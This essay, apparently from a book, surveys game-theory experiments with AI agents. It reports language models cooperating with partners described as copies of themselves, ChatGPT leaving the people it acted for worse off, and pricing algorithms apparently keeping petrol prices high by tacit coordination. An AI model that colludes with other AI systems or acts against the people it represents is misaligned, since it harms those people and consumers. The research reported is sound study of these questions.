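A language model has no use for the points it wins, unlike a student in Zurich, who could spend her winnings. Changing 5 points to 5,000 therefore changes only the prompt and doesn't raise the stakes the way a bigger jackpot does on *Golden Balls*.

This matters less if the question is how well a model pursues a goal somebody has given it, and much more if the question is what the model would want without instructions. In the first case, an experimenter can state the goal, vary the payoffs and see whether the moves change as they should. The experiment with the three types of agent that wrote programs was a test of this kind. In the second case, if a model gives up 2 points by cooperating, we can't say that it has made a sacrifice until we know that it valued the points.

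Tewolde and colleagues made the points matter by simulating a population in which models that earned more became more common. Under the new rules, this selection pressure increased cooperation, so the cooperative models were not just giving up points. But the individual models didn't learn or gain anything. Points do change a Q-learning player, but such a player is far simpler than a language model.

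Experiments could also let agents win something they need, such as computing time for a task they are already working on. Cooperating would then slow their work on that task. Somebody would still have assigned the task, so the experiment would test whether an agent gives up progress for its partner's sake, not what it would choose to work on.

### Playing against a copy

Experimenters often have a model play against itself. If two copies cooperate, the reason may be trust or just a shared habit. Running the model a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of its behavior, but the runs are not a thousand independent players, just as one person answering the same question a thousand times is not a thousand respondents.

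Playing different models against each other reduces this problem, and Tewolde and colleagues tried every pairing of their models. Models from different companies may still choose alike, because their training data overlap. Fixed strategies like those Affonso used work better, because the experimenter knows how the partner will respond to every move. But they can't show what happens when both players adapt.

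In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, an old model, defected essentially every time.

Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected when the score was 0 percent and always cooperated when it was 100 percent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent, where it did so 70 percent of the time. At higher scores it cooperated less and less, and it always defected against a partner described as identical.

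The six models' switch makes sense for players who care only about their own points but treat their choice as evidence about their partner's. The game has the same payoffs as the one with the paperclip maximizer, where cooperating required a 75 percent chance that the partner would make the same move. Kundu and colleagues propose a different account, in which a partner who doesn't follow a player's change of move keeps its original move. Suppose both players would normally defect and get 1 each. A player who switches to cooperation gets 2 if her partner switches too and 0 otherwise, so switching raises her expected score if the chance that the partner follows is above one half.

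The models' written reasoning fits this account. It often referred to the model's own payoff, and used Hofstadter's kind of argument more often as the score rose, but seldom referred to the total payoff to both players. Most of the models cooperated with their own kind, but apparently not out of concern for them, which answers the title's question fairly clearly.

The models were bad at judging whether a score was informative. In some cases, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which cannot predict a partner's move. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma were less influenced by it, but they still cooperated in about 25 and 67 percent of games, respectively, when the random score was 100 percent.

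The researchers also calculated real scores by comparing how the models answered existing tests. On a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that the scores were low and nearly all the models defected. On questions about morality or personality, the scores were higher and the models achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. But when models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they found each other very similar even on the hard academic questions. A dishonest partner could take advantage by sending a made-up score or explaining its answers in a familiar way, and then defecting.

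## AI systems that act on behalf of people

When a language model plays for points it can't exchange for anything, we can't tell whether it loses anything by cooperating. If it plays for a person who keeps the winnings, that person can clearly gain or lose. Economists call this person the principal and whoever acts for them the agent. The agent chooses the moves, but the utilities in the game are the principal's.

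This differs from a dilemma between two AI systems with aims of their own, because an agent can get its principal's preferences wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each has a guilt parameter of 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Each would rather they both got 3 points than get 5 while the other gets none, so for them it is an assurance game. But if they just tell their agents to earn as many points as possible, the agents will be in a prisoner's dilemma again and both will defect, leaving Anna and Ben with 1 point each. An agent that cooperated with everyone would make the opposite mistake if its principal were selfish.

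Ben may also treat Anna differently because he is dealing with her agent. His defection would hurt her just as much, but he might forget that the agent acts for a person, or expect it to defect when she would have cooperated.

### Letting ChatGPT decide

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five one-shot games online for money. In each pair, an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the earnings. In some pairs chance determined whether ChatGPT decided, and in others the player chose whether to delegate to it. The other player said in advance what they would do if ChatGPT decided and what they would do if the person did.

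| Partner's decision | When the person decided | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a player who had trusted them (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Offered when dividing 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Chose the most popular of five planets | 69% | 60% |

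The 7-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma is about half the gap that Karpus and colleagues found among Americans, who played with an AI whose points went to nobody. Distrust seems to explain more of the gap here. In this Stag Hunt, even a selfish player should cooperate if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, yet cooperation fell. People also became much less willing to trust ChatGPT with money, but when it sent them money, they returned only 8 percent less.

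Distrust was only part of the explanation, because some participants also seemed to care less about someone who acted through an AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated their concern for equality at 3.26 when a person decided and 2.99 when ChatGPT decided for that person, even though the same kind of person got the money in both cases.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the distrust was also a mistake, because ChatGPT always cooperated. This helped its partners but hurt the people it represented. With payoffs of T = 8, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, the cooperation rates imply the following average earnings.

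| | Person with the AI | Partner | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people decide | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| ChatGPT decides, and the partner knows | 2.96 | 6.53 | 4.75 |
| ChatGPT decides, and the partner treats it like a person | 3.24 | 6.32 | 4.78 |

Someone who cared only about money should have defected herself instead of delegating the decision to ChatGPT. She would have earned 5.80 on average, almost twice what ChatGPT earned for her.

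In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT's partners did better than they would have against a person. A news report on this experiment, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), instead says that people's reactions led to "worse outcomes for everyone involved". An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), put the loss in this game at 3 percent. Calculating the loss from the cooperation rates gives the same figure if we assume that two people treat each other as they treated ChatGPT, so the 3 percent leaves out the benefit of ChatGPT's own cooperation.

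### When nobody knows who decided

In other groups, partners knew that the player might have delegated, but not whether she had. In every game, they behaved much as they did towards people.

Dvorak and colleagues combine all the decisions into an index, which is higher when people make choices that tend to raise payoffs. When players could delegate openly, the index averaged 0.71 for decisions involving people and 0.63 for decisions involving ChatGPT. When players could delegate in secret, they did so 41 percent of the time. If their partners had taken this into account, we would expect an index of about 0.68, but it was 0.71, even though participants said they expected others to delegate.

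The way the researchers asked the question may partly explain this. People who wouldn't find out who had decided made only one choice, while people who would find out made two, one for each case. Seeing the two choices side by side may have suggested that the answers should differ.

Dvorak and colleagues argue that laws requiring people to disclose their use of AI could reduce cooperation unless something else, such as independent testing, increases trust in the AI. The prisoner's dilemma results support this worry only weakly. Treating ChatGPT like a person would have raised the average earnings in the table by less than 1 percent and the principal's earnings by about 9 percent, partly at her partner's expense.

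### How well did ChatGPT represent anyone?

In some groups, players answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT then played the role of a person with those preferences. Participants in these groups rated how well the AI's decisions matched the person's at 1.94 out of 4, compared with 1.54 in groups without the questions. They did not behave any better towards the AI.

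ChatGPT could do badly for the person it represented even when nobody's interests conflicted. In one game, two players each named a planet and earned more if they named the same one. Most people chose Earth, but ChatGPT rarely made the most popular choice.

A newer model might make different mistakes. Tewolde and colleagues told recent models to pursue their own payoffs, and all of them defected in one-shot games. People were wrong to expect ChatGPT to defect, but they might be right to expect it of an agent with those instructions.

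### Agents that can't change course

Delegating can also prevent people from changing their minds. This could help in a long game, where one disappointing round might otherwise make everyone stop cooperating.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this with groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 percent chance that they would all lose it.

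Each player keeps 20 units if everyone gives 2 a round, but can expect only 4 if nobody gives anything. This game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose 20 units are needed to reach the target is better off giving them. But each player would like the others to give more than their share.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each member chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when members set their program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. Nobody could change a program during the game. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that this stopped people from giving in to temptation or reacting angrily when others gave too little.

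The evidence for this is thin. Together, the delegating groups succeeded 20 times out of 23, compared with 8 out of 12 for the groups without programs. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five, and the groups without programs came from an earlier experiment.

A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found a disadvantage to using programs. Its 460 participants played in groups of four, and each group had a 50 percent chance of losing everything if it gave less than the target of 80 units. At that risk, players earn the same on average whether everyone gives nothing or everyone gives a fair share. When players could choose among five amounts in each round, 91 percent of the groups without programs reached the target, compared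 with about half of those with programs. With only three amounts to choose from, there was no significant difference.

The delegating groups were at least as generous as the others. With three amounts to choose from, they gave an average of almost 92 units in the first game, about 12 more than they needed. But their totals varied more, and a group that gave 78 units had the same chance of losing everything as a group that gave none. People who played for themselves could give more when they noticed they were falling short, while a program could do so only if its owner had foreseen the problem.

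Delegating seemed to help people recover from failure. Players who had missed the target in the first game could reprogram their agents for a second, and they gave substantially more. Among groups that played without agents, those that had failed gave less in the second game than those that had succeeded.

Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, these could not read each other before choosing. Someone who programmed her agent to be generous had committed herself, but the other players couldn't see this in time to rely on it.

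### Software that sets petrol prices

In the experiments so far, cooperation didn't hurt anyone outside the game. The prisoner's dilemma can also describe two petrol stations that each choose between keeping their price high (C) and undercutting the other (D). Both earn more if both keep their prices high, but drivers pay more.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany before and after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. German stations have to report price changes in real time, so the researchers had every station's prices from 2016 to 2018. They had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how each station set prices.

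According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the researchers looked at how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four habits fell within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified.

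Stations that adopted the software might have become more profitable for other reasons, such as a better manager. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's headquarters was promoting it. A brand's decision should not depend on who manages one station, so this share can help separate the effect of the software from the effect of the manager.

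Adoption raised margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices), but the size of the effect varies between versions of the study. In the table, the 2020 figures are from the working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), and the 2024 figure is from a marketing research institute's announcement of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024).

| Version | Rise in margins for adopters | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
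|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | About 15% | Almost 40% |
| 2024 | – | 30% |

In the working paper, stations that adopted the software and had no competitor in their postcode saw no significant rise in margins. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it. If both did, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. This pattern is more informative than the exact percentages, because if the software had only become better at predicting demand, we would expect stations without competitors to benefit too.

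Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, perhaps because the programs needed time to learn. Each station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. Quick retaliation makes undercutting less tempting. If the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a station's daily profits, a station that undercuts its rival gains 2 extra points a day until the rival responds. The total gain is 2 points if the response takes a day, but only about 0.08 if it takes an hour.

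### What the petrol study leaves open

The weakest part of the argument is that nobody observed the software, so a station's habits could have changed for some other reason. Using brands to predict adoption doesn't fully solve this, because headquarters might have introduced a new pricing policy at the same time as the software, and that policy alone could have raised margins. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

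It would be especially useful to know whether competing stations used the same program. In the simulations in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), prices stayed well above the competitive level only when one type of algorithm played against itself. When different algorithms competed, prices usually ended up near the competitive level. But *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers who choose programs that respond quickly to each other and can set only two possible prices. Under standard assumptions about profits, both sellers end up charging the monopoly price, without needing to use the same program.

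People can also stop a pricing algorithm from keeping prices high. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to use one. In one version, prices were higher at first but fell as people overrode the algorithm or undercut it, and fewer people used it over time. This may not happen at petrol stations because, according to Clark and Ershov, software companies claim that most users let the programs run without intervention.

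### When cooperation harms other people

In a prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" means doing what helps the players, whether or not it helps anyone else. In the original story, two guilty suspects who cooperate by staying silent get light sentences, which may be bad for people they might rob later.

Concern for others can therefore be a reason to defect. Suppose the owner of a petrol station values her rival's profits at a fraction w of her own, and the stations' payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If she ignores drivers and her rival keeps its price high, she should do the same when w is above 2/3, like any altruist with these payoffs.

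Now suppose she gives drivers' money the same weight w. When she undercuts a cooperator, she gains 2 points and her rival loses 3. Drivers gain at least the missing point, because they pay less for the petrol they would have bought anyway and some of them buy more. Her utility therefore rises by at least

2 − 3w + w = 2 − 2w,

which is positive whenever she cares about others less than about herself. If her rival has already cut his price, she gains at least 1 − w by doing the same. However kind she is, short of complete impartiality, she should defect. (Cheaper petrol also means more pollution, so somebody who cared about the climate might disagree.)

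This kind of cooperation is hard to outlaw. Competition authorities usually look for explicit communication between companies, and two programs that learn to punish price cuts don't need to communicate. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could instead test pricing programs in simulated markets to see whether they punish rivals for cutting prices. But a competitive station will also cut its price when its neighbour does, so a test would have to distinguish a program that cuts prices to win customers back from one that cuts them to deter its rival from competing.

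A shared program could make coordination easier still, because one company would have information from several competitors. Plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents. They claimed that the software had let landlords coordinate on higher rents.

Petrol stations are a relatively easy case for an agent, because their owners mostly want profit. An agent bargaining over a tenant's rent would also have to know how much she minds moving, and whether she would feel bad about driving a hard bargain with an elderly landlord. A field trial could ask tenants to rank the possible deals, then randomly assign them to negotiate for themselves or through an agent. It should record the results for tenants and landlords separately, since ChatGPT raised average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma while making the people it acted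 for worse off. It should also track what other renters in the area pay, since their rents might rise if the agents learned to cooperate with each other.
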